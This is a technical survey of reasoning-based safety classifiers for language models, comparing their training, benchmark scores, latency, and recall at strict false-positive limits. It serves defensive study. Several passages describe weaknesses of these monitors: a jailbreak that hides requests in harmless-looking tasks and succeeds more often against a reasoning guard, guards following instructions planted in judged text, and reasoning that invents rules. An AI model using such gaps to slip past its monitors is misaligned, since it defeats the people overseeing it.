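Here I is the instruction, X the user's prompt, S the response, R the written reasoning and Y the labels. P is the probability the guard gives to the exact text of the reasoning and labels, and E is the average over the training examples. The logarithm splits into log P(R | I, X, S) + log P(Y | R, I, X, S). The first term trains the guard to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning, and the second trains it to give the right labels after that reasoning. Most of the tokens are reasoning. The finished 8B guard writes about 260 tokens per query, while a version trained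 only on labels writes 17.

### Preference training on hard samples

After fine-tuning, the guard still answers some training examples inconsistently. To find them, Liu and colleagues generated several outputs from the guard for every example, with enough randomness that they differed. They kept an example as a hard sample if it had at least one right and one wrong output. They also trained three more guards on different subsets of the data and added the hard samples from those guards. This gave about 15,000 pairs for the 8B model, each containing a correct and an incorrect output for the same example.

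The next stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to make the better of two texts more likely relative to the worse one. The loss is:

L = −E[α · log σ(A − B)]

A = β · log[P(correct output) ÷ P_ref(correct output)]

B = β · log[P(incorrect output) ÷ P_ref(incorrect output)]

Each output includes the reasoning and the labels. P_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the guard from before this stage, so A measures how much more likely the correct output has become since then, and B measures the same change for the incorrect output. σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.01, controls how far the guard may move from the frozen copy.

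The weight α gives more influence to examples that the guard usually gets wrong:

α = 1 + Norm(k_incorrect − k_correct, γ)

The two k values are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs, and Norm rescales their difference to lie between −γ and γ. With γ = 0.2, every weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and the correct label is harmless. The guard produces four outputs. Three label the prompt harmful and one labels it harmless. The number of wrong outputs minus right ones is 3 − 1 = 2, the largest possible for a mixed set of four, so if Norm scales evenly, the weight is 1.2. With two right and two wrong it would be 1.0, and with three right and one wrong it would be 0.8.

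Training pairs the one correct output with one of the incorrect ones. At the start, the guard is identical to its frozen copy, so A and B are both zero and the loss is 1.2 × 0.693 = 0.83. If each token of a 260-token correct output then becomes about 8% more likely, the output's log ratio is 20 and A is 0.2. If the incorrect output's log ratio falls to −30, B is −0.3, so A − B is 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.57.

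The hardest examples count only one and a half times as much as the easiest, so the selection of examples probably matters more than the weights. A drawback of the selection is that it excludes examples the guard always gets wrong, because they have no correct output to prefer. An example that the guard usually seems to get wrong may also have a bad label, in which case the formula gives extra weight to the labeling mistake.

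### GuardReasoner's results and where they come from

Liu and colleagues tested the guard on 13 benchmarks: six for harmful prompts, five for harmful responses and two for refusals. For each task, they averaged the F1 scores, weighted by benchmark size. GuardReasoner 8B averaged 81.09 on harmful prompts, compared with 77.99 for WildGuard, a direct classifier with seven billion parameters.

The six prompt benchmarks are not all independent tests of GuardReasoner, because three of them (WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and Aegis) share a source with its training data. Those three make up 71% of the weighted average, and over two thirds of GuardReasoner's training examples come from WildGuard's training set. GuardReasoner does not beat WildGuard on any of the other three benchmarks. It scores 72.0 against WildGuard's 72.1 on OpenAI's moderation set and 91.9 against 98.9 on HarmBench, and the two tie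 on SimpleSafetyTests.

GuardReasoner's whole lead over WildGuard comes from ToxicChat, where it scores 8 points higher. Without ToxicChat, the weighted averages would be 82.7 for GuardReasoner and 83.0 for WildGuard.

Much of the advantage over WildGuard may come from an extra source of training data, BeaverTails. Liu and colleagues also report scores for smaller training sets, whose sizes match what remains after removing one source at a time. Before preference training, the 8B guard scored 80.35 on harmful prompts with all four sources and 80.13 without ToxicChat, so the ToxicChat examples made little difference. Without BeaverTails, the score fell to 77.83, which erased the lead over WildGuard.

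The paper's largest claim is that GuardReasoner beats Llama Guard 3 by 20.84 points, averaged over the three tasks. More than half of that lead comes from refusal detection, where GuardReasoner scores 90 and Llama Guard 3 scores 56. Llama Guard models give a safety verdict and have no label for refusals, so refusal detection is a poor test of them. On the two harm tasks alone, the lead is about 14 points, but Llama Guard 3 scores higher on OpenAI's moderation set (79.7) and HarmBench (98.9).

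GuardReasoner also beats GPT-4o, the model that wrote the reasoning it was trained on, by 5.5 points when GPT-4o is told to reason step by step. But without that instruction, GPT-4o refused 37% of the classification requests, and Liu and colleagues counted those refusals as "harmful" or "refusal" verdicts. The lead may partly reflect how often a general-purpose model refuses such requests.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning?

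To isolate the effect of reasoning, Liu and colleagues trained guards of all three sizes on the same examples and varied only whether the guard learned to write an analysis. The scores are F1 averaged over the three tasks.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuardTrain | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four sources | 72.3 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning, all four sources | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
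| Reasoning plus preference training | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

(For the 1B model trained on labels from all four sources, the paper prints an average of 74.7, but the three scores behind it average 72.3.)

At 8B, reasoning appears to add almost 16 points on identical examples, but the label-only guard in that comparison scored 11 points lower than one trained on WildGuardTrain alone. This suggests that something went wrong when Liu and colleagues mixed the sources. The label-only guard's score on refusals fell from 88 to 57, while its score on harmful responses was 79.8, close to the reasoning version's 80.0. At 1B and 3B, the label-only guard is similarly close to the reasoning version on one task and far behind on others.

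One possible explanation is that the four sources label different things, so a guard trained only on labels learned an inconsistent output format, which the written reasoning happened to fix. The gain over the better label-only guard at each size is 4 to 9 points, though part of that comes from the additional data. Preference training adds at most one more point.

*ThinkGuard* provides a cleaner control. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, took Llama Guard 3 and trained it further on up to 15,000 examples from BeaverTails, each with a critique that GPT-4o or a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written to explain the known label. They trained a second copy on labels alone. The loss for ThinkGuard is the sum of two terms:

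L = L_label + L_critique

The label term rewards the correct verdict, and the critique term rewards reproducing the critique after that verdict. ThinkGuard gives its verdict in one turn and its critique in a second, so a developer can stop after the verdict and save the computation needed for the critique. It therefore works as a direct classifier, even though it was trained on critiques. Because it decides before writing anything, critiques can improve its verdicts only by changing the model's weights during training.

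| F1 score | Llama Guard 3 | Labels only | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.5 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 43.4 | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 77.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 72.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Reported average | 64.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 |

About three quarters of ThinkGuard's improvement over Llama Guard 3 comes from the additional labels, and the remaining 2.5 points come from the critiques. The critiques didn't help on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, but they added 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix. This would fit with explanations teaching something more general than the patterns of one dataset, although the OpenAI set shows no such benefit. The paper's headline gain of 27 points in macro F1, an average that gives every harm category equal weight, applies only to BeaverTails. The copy trained only on labels achieved 26 of those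 points, so the headline gain is a poor measure of the critiques' value.

Scores like these are comparable only within a paper. For GPT-4o on ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 64, Wen and colleagues 40, and Zheng and colleagues 23. The papers use different instructions for GPT-4o and different scoring rules. For example, Wen and colleagues require most guards to get both the harm category and the verdict right.

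### RSafe: learning from the verdict alone

A developer can also train a guard to reason without giving it any reasoning to copy. Zheng and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that can already reason to some extent, and trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they receive a high reward. They used about 10,000 labelled examples, a twelfth of GuardReasoner's total, including harmless prompts that look dangerous, to discourage false alarms.

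The instructions list 18 harm categories and ask for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. For each example the guard writes four outputs, and a simple program scores each one:

reward = a × format + (1 − a) × accuracy

Format is 1 if the output contains reasoning followed by a verdict in the required form. Accuracy is 1 if the verdict is also correct. The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Training compares each reward with the average for the four outputs, raises the probability of outputs above the average and lowers that of outputs below it. A penalty keeps the guard close to its starting point.

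If the guard gives one correct verdict in four on the locked-car question, all in the right format, and a has an invented value of 0.1, the rewards are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.325. The correct output is 0.675 above the average, and each of the others is 0.225 below it. If all four outputs were right, or all four wrong, every difference would be zero and the guard would learn nothing from the accuracy reward. So with this method, as with GuardReasoner's preference training, the guard learns mainly from examples it only sometimes gets right.

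In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, RSafe and GuardReasoner 8B perform almost equally, with unweighted averages of 0.818 and 0.821 over six benchmarks. RSafe is ahead on all three prompt benchmarks and behind on two of the three response benchmarks. Four of the six benchmarks share a source with RSafe's training data, so the results are good evidence that 10,000 training examples can be enough on familiar data, but weak evidence of how well RSafe handles new attacks.

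The ablations suggest that reasoning and reinforcement learning work only in combination. A version that reasoned without reinforcement learning averaged 0.70, and a version without reasoning averaged 0.71, so just telling a capable model to think before it answers was no better than letting it answer directly.

For out-of-distribution data, Zheng and colleagues used WildGuardTest, which has its own list of harm categories and was absent from RSafe's training.

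| F1 score on WildGuardTest | All prompts | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.772 | 0.872 | 0.609 |
| RSafe, original categories | 0.772 | 0.845 | 0.668 |
| RSafe, WildGuardTest's categories | 0.823 | 0.899 | 0.717 |

With its original categories, RSafe only tied with a direct classifier overall, doing better on adversarial prompts and worse on plain ones. Replacing the list of categories in its instructions raised its score by 5 points without retraining. Llama Guard can also accept a new list, but only RSafe was given one in the comparison, so the result doesn't establish that the adaptation depends on reasoning.

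### IntentionReasoner: rewriting doubtful requests

A guard with only two verdicts must block or pass a request whose purpose is unclear. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third option, which is to rewrite the request. Its guard analyses what the user may want and then assigns one of four labels: completely unharmful, borderline unharmful, borderline harmful or completely harmful. It refuses only completely harmful requests. If a request is borderline harmful, the guard removes the risky part and sends the new version to the protected model. For example, a question about how fraudsters deceive elderly people might become a question about how to recognise such fraud.

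Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the guard model on about 163,000 queries, for which DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning, label and rewritten query. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 24,000 selected queries. The reward is the sum of five parts, for correct format, the right label, a safe rewrite, a useful rewrite and short output. A label next to the correct one often gets half the credit.

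Shen and colleagues report an average F1 of 99.4 for the largest version of IntentionReasoner, compared with 77.9 for GuardReasoner 8B and 74.2 for WildGuard. These scores are not directly comparable, because every wrong verdict counts against the other guards, while a harmless request counts as a false alarm for IntentionReasoner only if it labels the request completely harmful. An unnecessary rewrite therefore doesn't lower its score. The training also rewarded IntentionReasoner for rewrites that WildGuard classified as safe, and the test used WildGuard again to judge whether its rewrites were safe.

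The jailbreak experiment is more informative, though small. Shen and colleagues applied five attacks to 50 harmful requests and checked the answers with Llama Guard 3. Without a guard, 74.4% of attempts against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded. WildGuard reduced this to 5.6%, GuardReasoner 8B to 8.8% and the largest IntentionReasoner to 0.4%, which is one success in 250 attempts. The difference between WildGuard and GuardReasoner comes from one attack that hides the request inside a harmless-looking task. It succeeded 20 times in 50 against GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, and 11 times against WildGuard, which classifies directly.

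IntentionReasoner's low rate came almost entirely from fine-tuning, as the version without reinforcement learning did equally well (0.4%). Rewriting also means that a researcher or novelist with a legitimate reason for the original question gets an answer to a different one, and may not know that the guard changed the question. None of these figures measure this drawback.

### Guards that read the policy each time

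The guards described so far learn what counts as harmful mostly from labelled examples. OpenAI points out that a conventional classifier is never given the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to relabel data and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the developer's policy directly. It is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the judgments of human experts. This training teaches the model to apply policies in general, so a developer can write a rule about cheating in a video game, for example, and use it immediately.

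OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model received several policies at once and had to label the content correctly under all of them.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
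| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before guard training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before guard training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The test is strict. A score of 46% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies and independent errors. Guard training raised this score by 11 to 14 points, but raised F1 on the public benchmarks by only 2.5 to 4 points. The underlying models could already reason, so training mostly added skill at applying unfamiliar or overlapping policies. Size made little difference, and the 20B guard matched or slightly beat the 120B one on both public sets.

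The result on OpenAI's moderation set also benefits from a good match between policy and labels. OpenAI labelled the set in 2022 and tested the models with its own policies, adjusted for later changes. A guard that perfectly applied a different definition of harm would still lose points wherever the two definitions differ.

According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy instead, particularly on complex risks. Reading a policy also depends on someone writing one that covers the new danger, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for RSafe.

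Like Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard might follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models say a phrase that their system instructions prohibited. The 20B guard resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the model it is based on. The test used ordinary chat, and OpenAI advises against using these guards for chat, so the results don't measure how often planted instructions would change a verdict. They are still a reason to measure that before relying on the guard against attackers.

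### Can a person check the reasoning?

Liu and colleagues tried to use GuardReasoner's explanations to find mistakes in the benchmarks. Three annotators relabeled cases where the guard disagreed with the official label, with the guard's verdict and explanation in view. After the corrections, GuardReasoner's average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, and the explanations may well have helped the annotators notice.

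But the new score overstates the guard's accuracy. The annotators reviewed only the cases that counted against GuardReasoner, so every label they changed improved its result. Reading an argument for changing the labels beforehand may also have led them to change more. On harmful prompts, the corrections raised GuardReasoner's score by 8.8 points and Llama Guard 3's by 0.9.

A convincing explanation may also have little to do with the verdict. Liu and colleagues call human agreement a crude proxy for explainability and say they did not study whether the reasoning and the verdict match. ThinkGuard writes its critique after the verdict, so the critique cannot have influenced the verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy it received. A reviewer can catch an invented rule by comparing the explanation with the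 policy. To find out whether the reasoning affects the verdict, a developer would have to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

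## Does reasoning help when false alarms must be rare?

The results for reasoning-based guards so far are mostly F1 scores, measured at a single threshold that often allows far more false alarms than a busy service could accept. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested stricter thresholds at Apple. On safety tests, writing out the reasoning made seven of nine models more accurate overall, but it made all nine catch fewer harmful items when false positives were capped at 1%.

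### How a written verdict becomes a score

Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training data as their main safety model. They also tested eight general models without fine-tuning them: two sizes of Llama 3, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and three models built for reasoning (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1). The nine test sets come from the benchmarks used for GuardReasoner. Four contain prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, Aegis and WildGuardTest) and five contain responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest again).

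Each model ran in two modes, one where it wrote its reasoning before its verdict and one where it had to give the verdict immediately. The fine-tuned model was trained on written reasoning, so the comparison shows the effect of writing reasoning during use, not of training on it.

To get a score, the software supplies the start of the answer, up to the point where the next word must be "Safe" or "Unsafe". It then reads the model's probability for each word:

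score = P(Unsafe) ÷ [P(Unsafe) + P(Safe)]

If the two probabilities are 0.72 and 0.18, the score is 0.8. In the reasoning mode, the software reads the probabilities after the model finishes reasoning, so the score depends on that reasoning.

### Recall at 1% false positives

At the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned guard was right 80.6% of the time with reasoning and 76.9% without. But with reasoning, it flagged 15.3% of the harmless items. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of them, its recall fell from 76.9% to 13.8%. Under the same limit, its recall without reasoning was 40.0%.

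| False alarms allowed per 1,000 harmless items | Caught per 1,000 harmful items, with reasoning | Caught per 1,000 harmful items, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 198 |
| 10 | 138 | 400 |
| 30 | 322 | 548 |
| 50 | 460 | 626 |

With ten false alarms allowed, the guard catches 262 more of every thousand harmful items without reasoning than with it. Both modes do poorly, since even the better one misses 600 of the thousand. If only one prompt in a thousand is an attack, as in the earlier example, more than 95% of the flags would be false alarms in either mode.

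The higher accuracy with reasoning is also partly an effect of the threshold. On OpenAI's moderation set, accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without, but the ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.921 with reasoning and 0.950 without. The direct mode ranked the items better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it. Its ROC-AUC was higher on eight of the nine test sets, so a developer who can tune the threshold has little reason to prefer this guard's reasoning mode.

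### Polarised scores

Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to what they call polarisation. With reasoning, the fine-tuned guard scored most items below 0.1 or above 0.9, including items it got wrong. Without reasoning, it scored more items between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong verdicts tended to be among them.

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and gives 700 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones nearly identical scores of about 0.99. Reducing the false alarms to ten requires a threshold within that narrow range of scores. If the order within the range is close to random, removing 90% of the false alarms also removes about 90% of the correct flags, so the guard catches only about 70 attacks. If the 100 harmless prompts had scored 0.6 instead, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed all the false alarms and kept all 700 correct flags.

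The researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score to see where the confidence came from. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the original Llama-3-8B gave "unsafe" a 9% probability at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. The average score rose in the same way across all the false alarms they examined, including those of the fine-tuned guard.

But this average covers only harmless items that the model ended up flagging, so the selection itself partly accounts for the rise. The same paper reports how reasoning changed the original Llama-3-8B's verdicts on all the harmless items. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 of them. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new mistakes, leaving 453, so it removed more than half of the false alarms at the default threshold. The remaining ones are a problem at strict thresholds because they look as certain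 as correct verdicts.

Adjusting the scores afterwards can't fix this if their order stays the same. Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the scores rank the items. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, pulls extreme scores back towards the middle, but with two possible verdicts it leaves the ranking unchanged. It could make a score of 0.99 better calibrated without catching any more attacks at the same false positive rate. A useful remedy has to add information that changes the ranking.

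### Limits of the Apple result

The fine-tuned guard shares its training data with the released GuardReasoner but lacks the later stage of preference training on hard examples. That stage could improve or worsen the ranking. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B had a recall of 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without, so nearly all of the 26-point gap appeared during training. A different training method might produce a smaller gap.

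The size of the effect also varies by test set. On XSTest's responses, the fine-tuned guard's recall at 1% false positives was 0% with reasoning and 78.2% without, while on SafeRLHF it was 1.9% and 13.0%. Reasoning lowered this guard's recall on all nine sets, but K2-Think caught more of the harmful Aegis prompts with reasoning (40.9%) than without (28.4%).

Some of these figures are based on very few prompts. Aegis has 359 prompts, and the published rates imply that only about 130 are harmless, so a 1% limit allows only one false alarm. The second-highest score among the harmless prompts then determines the recall for the whole set.

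Wrong labels could have a large effect at such strict limits. If a prompt labelled harmless is actually harmful, a guard that recognises this will give it a high score, which counts towards the few false alarms allowed. GuardReasoner reports that its annotators wanted to change many labels in these same benchmarks. Some of the reasoning mode's confident "mistakes" may therefore be correct, although I doubt this explains a gap on all nine sets.

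### Averaging the two scores

Chegini and colleagues' main remedy is to run both modes and average their scores. The direct score helps rank prompts that reasoning scores almost identically, so a threshold can separate them. For example, if reasoning gives two prompts a score of 0.99 and the direct mode gives them 0.9 and 0.3, the averages are about 0.95 and 0.65.

They report averaged safety results for the five general models that were not built for reasoning:

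| Model | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, averaged | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 65.8% | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% | 77.7% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% | 81.9% | 79.4% | 81.8% |
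| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% | 81.8% | 80.5% | 82.2% |

Averaging recovers most of the lost recall and usually keeps the higher accuracy. But it beats the direct mode's recall by at most 1.3 points, and for the largest Qwen model it is three points worse. It also requires reasoning on every prompt, plus a second verdict. For these models, a service that only needs high recall at a strict threshold would do about as well with the direct score alone. Chegini and colleagues give no averaged result for the fine-tuned guard, where the gap is widest.

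Averaging helped more in a second task, where the models had to detect answers that their source documents didn't support. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B's recall on a set of Covid-19 questions was 70.6% with reasoning, 26.6% without it, and 79.2% with the average. A model may have more to reason about when it checks an answer against a document than when it judges a short prompt.

The researchers also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning, but the direct mode still did better on average. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than reading the probabilities. QwQ-32B's recall from stated confidence was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, and it was zero on several test sets. If a model gives many items the same round number, such as 95, no threshold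 can separate them.

### A second test with a much smaller guard

Na found a similar gap in June 2026 after training a guard, LeanGuard, on GuardReasoner's examples with the written reasoning removed. LeanGuard is an encoder with only 395 million parameters. It reads the whole text at once and outputs a label without generating words. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning-based guard.

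These figures are close to Apple's, but LeanGuard's underlying model is also newer than the other guard's and has a different architecture, and either difference could affect the ranking. In a more controlled comparison, Na trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so reasoning did not improve it. Na reports only F1 for that pair, so the Apple study remains the better evidence about strict thresholds.

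Na also argues that the guard settles on its verdict before it writes the reasoning. When Na regenerated the reasoning several times for each input, the majority verdict changed in only 5% of cases. This shows the verdict is stable, but it would be just as stable if the guard needed its reasoning and reached the same conclusion each time. In a more direct test, Na trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. The classifier's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

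That is hard to reconcile with Apple's rising scores, but the two teams measured different things. Chegini and colleagues used the probability of the verdict itself and averaged over false alarms, while Na used a separate classifier on the model's internal state. Reasoning also cleared 705 false alarms in the Apple study, so it can change verdicts, at least in a model without guard training. Fine-tuning a guard on reasoning written to support a known label may make it more likely to justify its initial verdict.

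### The delay of written reasoning

A reasoning-based guard is slow because it has to write text before giving its verdict. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from GuardReasoner's, measured the time per request for many guards while each processed eight requests at once.

| Guard | Tokens before the verdict is complete | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3 | 29 ms |
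| ThinkGuard 8B, verdict only | 7 | 38 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 12 | 64 ms |
| WildGuard 7B | 21 | 74 ms |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 279 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 284 | 622 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 285 | 792 ms |

GuardReasoner 8B took about 27 times as long as the same-sized Llama Guard 3. A smaller reasoning-based guard helps only partly, because it generates just as much text. Even the 1B version was more than six times slower than the 8B Qwen3Guard. For ThinkGuard, only the optional critique is slow, adding 1.45 seconds.

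These times probably understate how long a user waits. They appear to be batch times divided by the number of requests in the batch, but every request waits while the guard generates text. If so, GuardReasoner 8B takes about six seconds to finish a batch of eight. A service could start generating the answer while the guard is still reasoning, but it would waste that computation on every blocked request and would still have to hold the answer back until the guard finished.

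### Reasoning without words

Latent-reasoning guards are designed to keep the intermediate reasoning steps without writing them out as text. At each step, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it chooses the next token. Normally, the model takes that token as its next input. A latent-reasoning model instead takes the hidden state, which can carry more information than a single token.

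REALGUARD starts from a trained GuardReasoner model. Training replaces the written reasoning with latent steps in three stages, first for the harmfulness of the request, then for refusal, and then for the harmfulness of the response. The trained guard takes up to six latent steps and stops early when it gives a probability above 0.7 to a marker that ends the reasoning. The 8B version averaged 1.6 steps, which cut the time per request from 792 milliseconds to 57, and its average F1 was 84.9, up from 84.0.

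To check whether the latent steps helped, Liu and colleagues also trained GuardReasoner further on labels alone. At the 8B size, this direct version scored two points lower than a matched run of REALGUARD, with the largest difference in detecting refusals. On harmful requests, the direct version did slightly better than the original GuardReasoner at all three sizes, which agrees with Na's finding that written reasoning adds little on such requests.

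REALGUARD was somewhat less accurate than GuardReasoner on prompts written as attacks. Its F1 was 92.6 compared with 93.6 for the 8B versions, and 89.2 compared with 92.0 for the 1B versions. Only the 3B versions performed equally well. The reasoning that REALGUARD replaced may have helped detect disguised requests, at least in the smallest model.

### LR-GUARD

REALGUARD still takes its latent steps one after another, while LR-GUARD processes all of its latent steps in one pass (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). LR-GUARD learns from ARBITER, an earlier guard that writes the strongest argument that a prompt is safe, the strongest argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. For the question "How can I not bomb the test at school?", the safe reading is about failing an exam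 and the unsafe one is about an explosive.

LR-GUARD adds 32 learned placeholder tokens after the prompt: eight for the safe reading, eight for the unsafe reading and sixteen for the comparison. Because these tokens are part of the input, the model doesn't have to generate them. The later ones can still draw on the earlier ones, so the order of the argument survives. Training combines three losses:

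L = L_distillation + L_verdict + L_reconstruction

The first loss trains LR-GUARD to resemble ARBITER. For each of the three parts, it compares a numerical summary of ARBITER's written text, h, with a summary of LR-GUARD's placeholders, z, and adds 1 − cos(h, z), which is zero when the two point in the same direction. It also rewards LR-GUARD for giving the two verdicts probabilities similar to ARBITER's. If ARBITER's verdict is wrong, training ignores its comparison and verdict and gives its two readings a quarter of their usual weight. The second loss rewards the correct verdict, and the third trains an add-on that can write out ARBITER's reasoning from the placeholders on request.

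| Output | ARBITER, one request at a time | LR-GUARD, one request at a time | ARBITER, batches of 50 | LR-GUARD, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 9,360 ms | 70 ms | 558 ms | 25 ms |
| Verdict and the unsafe phrases | 9,821 ms | 505 ms | 664 ms | 61 ms |
| Verdict, phrases and reconstructed reasoning | – | 2,800 ms | – | 145 ms |

Islam and colleagues report that, on single requests, LR-GUARD is 19 times as fast as its teacher, ARBITER, for the full output and 133 times as fast for the first verdict alone. But ARBITER is unusually slow, writing for more than nine seconds, and a direct classifier would also be much faster. The best guards without reasoning that trained on the same datasets were at most 1.5 F1 points behind LR-GUARD. On WildGuard's test set, WildGuard and LR-GUARD both scored 88.9.

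Islam and colleagues also tested whether the latent reasoning affects the verdict by replacing the hidden states at the placeholders with those from another prompt. LR-GUARD usually became less confident in the correct verdict when the other prompt had the opposite label, and on average became more confident when it had the same label. So the latent reasoning influences the verdict, but the reconstructed text is a less reliable guide to that verdict. One annotator checked 100 prompts and found that the conclusion of the reconstructed reasoning disagreed with the guard's verdict in 15 of them.

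On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful and harmless prompts, LR-GUARD caught 96.7% of the harmful prompts, slightly more than ARBITER. But it also wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones, nine times the limit in the Apple study. Its precision was still 99% because the set contains few harmless prompts. Calculated from the published rates, there were about 210, of which LR-GUARD flagged 19. On unfamiliar data, its false positive rate ranged from 4.0% on XSTest to 40% on a newer version of Aegis.

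The LR-GUARD and REALGUARD papers don't report recall at 1% false positives, so it is unclear whether latent reasoning also produces confident mistakes. The closest result is from a version of LR-GUARD trained on ToxicChat, which caught 85.4% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat's test set with a 1.38% false positive rate. On WildGuard's test set, the same version caught only 62.6%, with a 6.6% false positive rate.

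## What makes a guardrail universal, and does one guard suffice?

Developers use the term "universal guardrail" for at least four kinds of guard:

- one that works in many languages
- one that accepts images or audio as well as text
- one that can apply many different safety policies
- one that handles many interfaces, such as single prompts, conversations and agent logs

A guard can be universal in one of these senses and narrow in the others. CREST, for example, covers 100 languages but applies a single definition of harm and handles only text. Being universal in any of the four senses also doesn't mean that a guard stops universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work for many harmful requests, so a guard that covers 100 languages may still miss one written in English.

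### CREST: from 13 languages to 100

Guards trained mainly on English can fail badly in other languages. In tests by Wang and Li on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, WildGuard had an F1 score of 93.9 on English prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones. Training on every language is impractical because most have very little labelled safety data. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trained a small guard on 13 languages and relied on similarities between languages to cover the rest.

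They started with XLM-R, a text encoder pretrained on unlabelled text in 100 languages, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They machine-translated one set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages.
2. XLM-R computed a vector for each translated prompt, and they averaged these to get one vector per language.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorted the 100 vectors into eight groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats.
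4. From each group they chose one or two languages with plentiful data. The 13 were Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese.
5. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R on all of them to output "safe" or "unsafe".

The method depends on XLM-R giving similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in related languages. If it does, a boundary between safe and unsafe learned from Hindi should also be roughly right for Marathi. Bansal and Mishra say they chose eight groups because that number gave the highest inertia. But inertia measures how spread out the vectors are within their groups and is highest with a single group, so the reason for choosing eight is unclear.

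The table gives average F1 scores over six benchmarks. English is the only language in it that was part of the training data.

| Language | CREST-Base (279M parameters) | CREST-Large (560M parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| Javanese | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Slovenian | 82.2 | 86.3 |
| Marathi | 83.4 | 85.6 |
| Thai | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Hausa | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| Icelandic | 78.5 | 82.6 |

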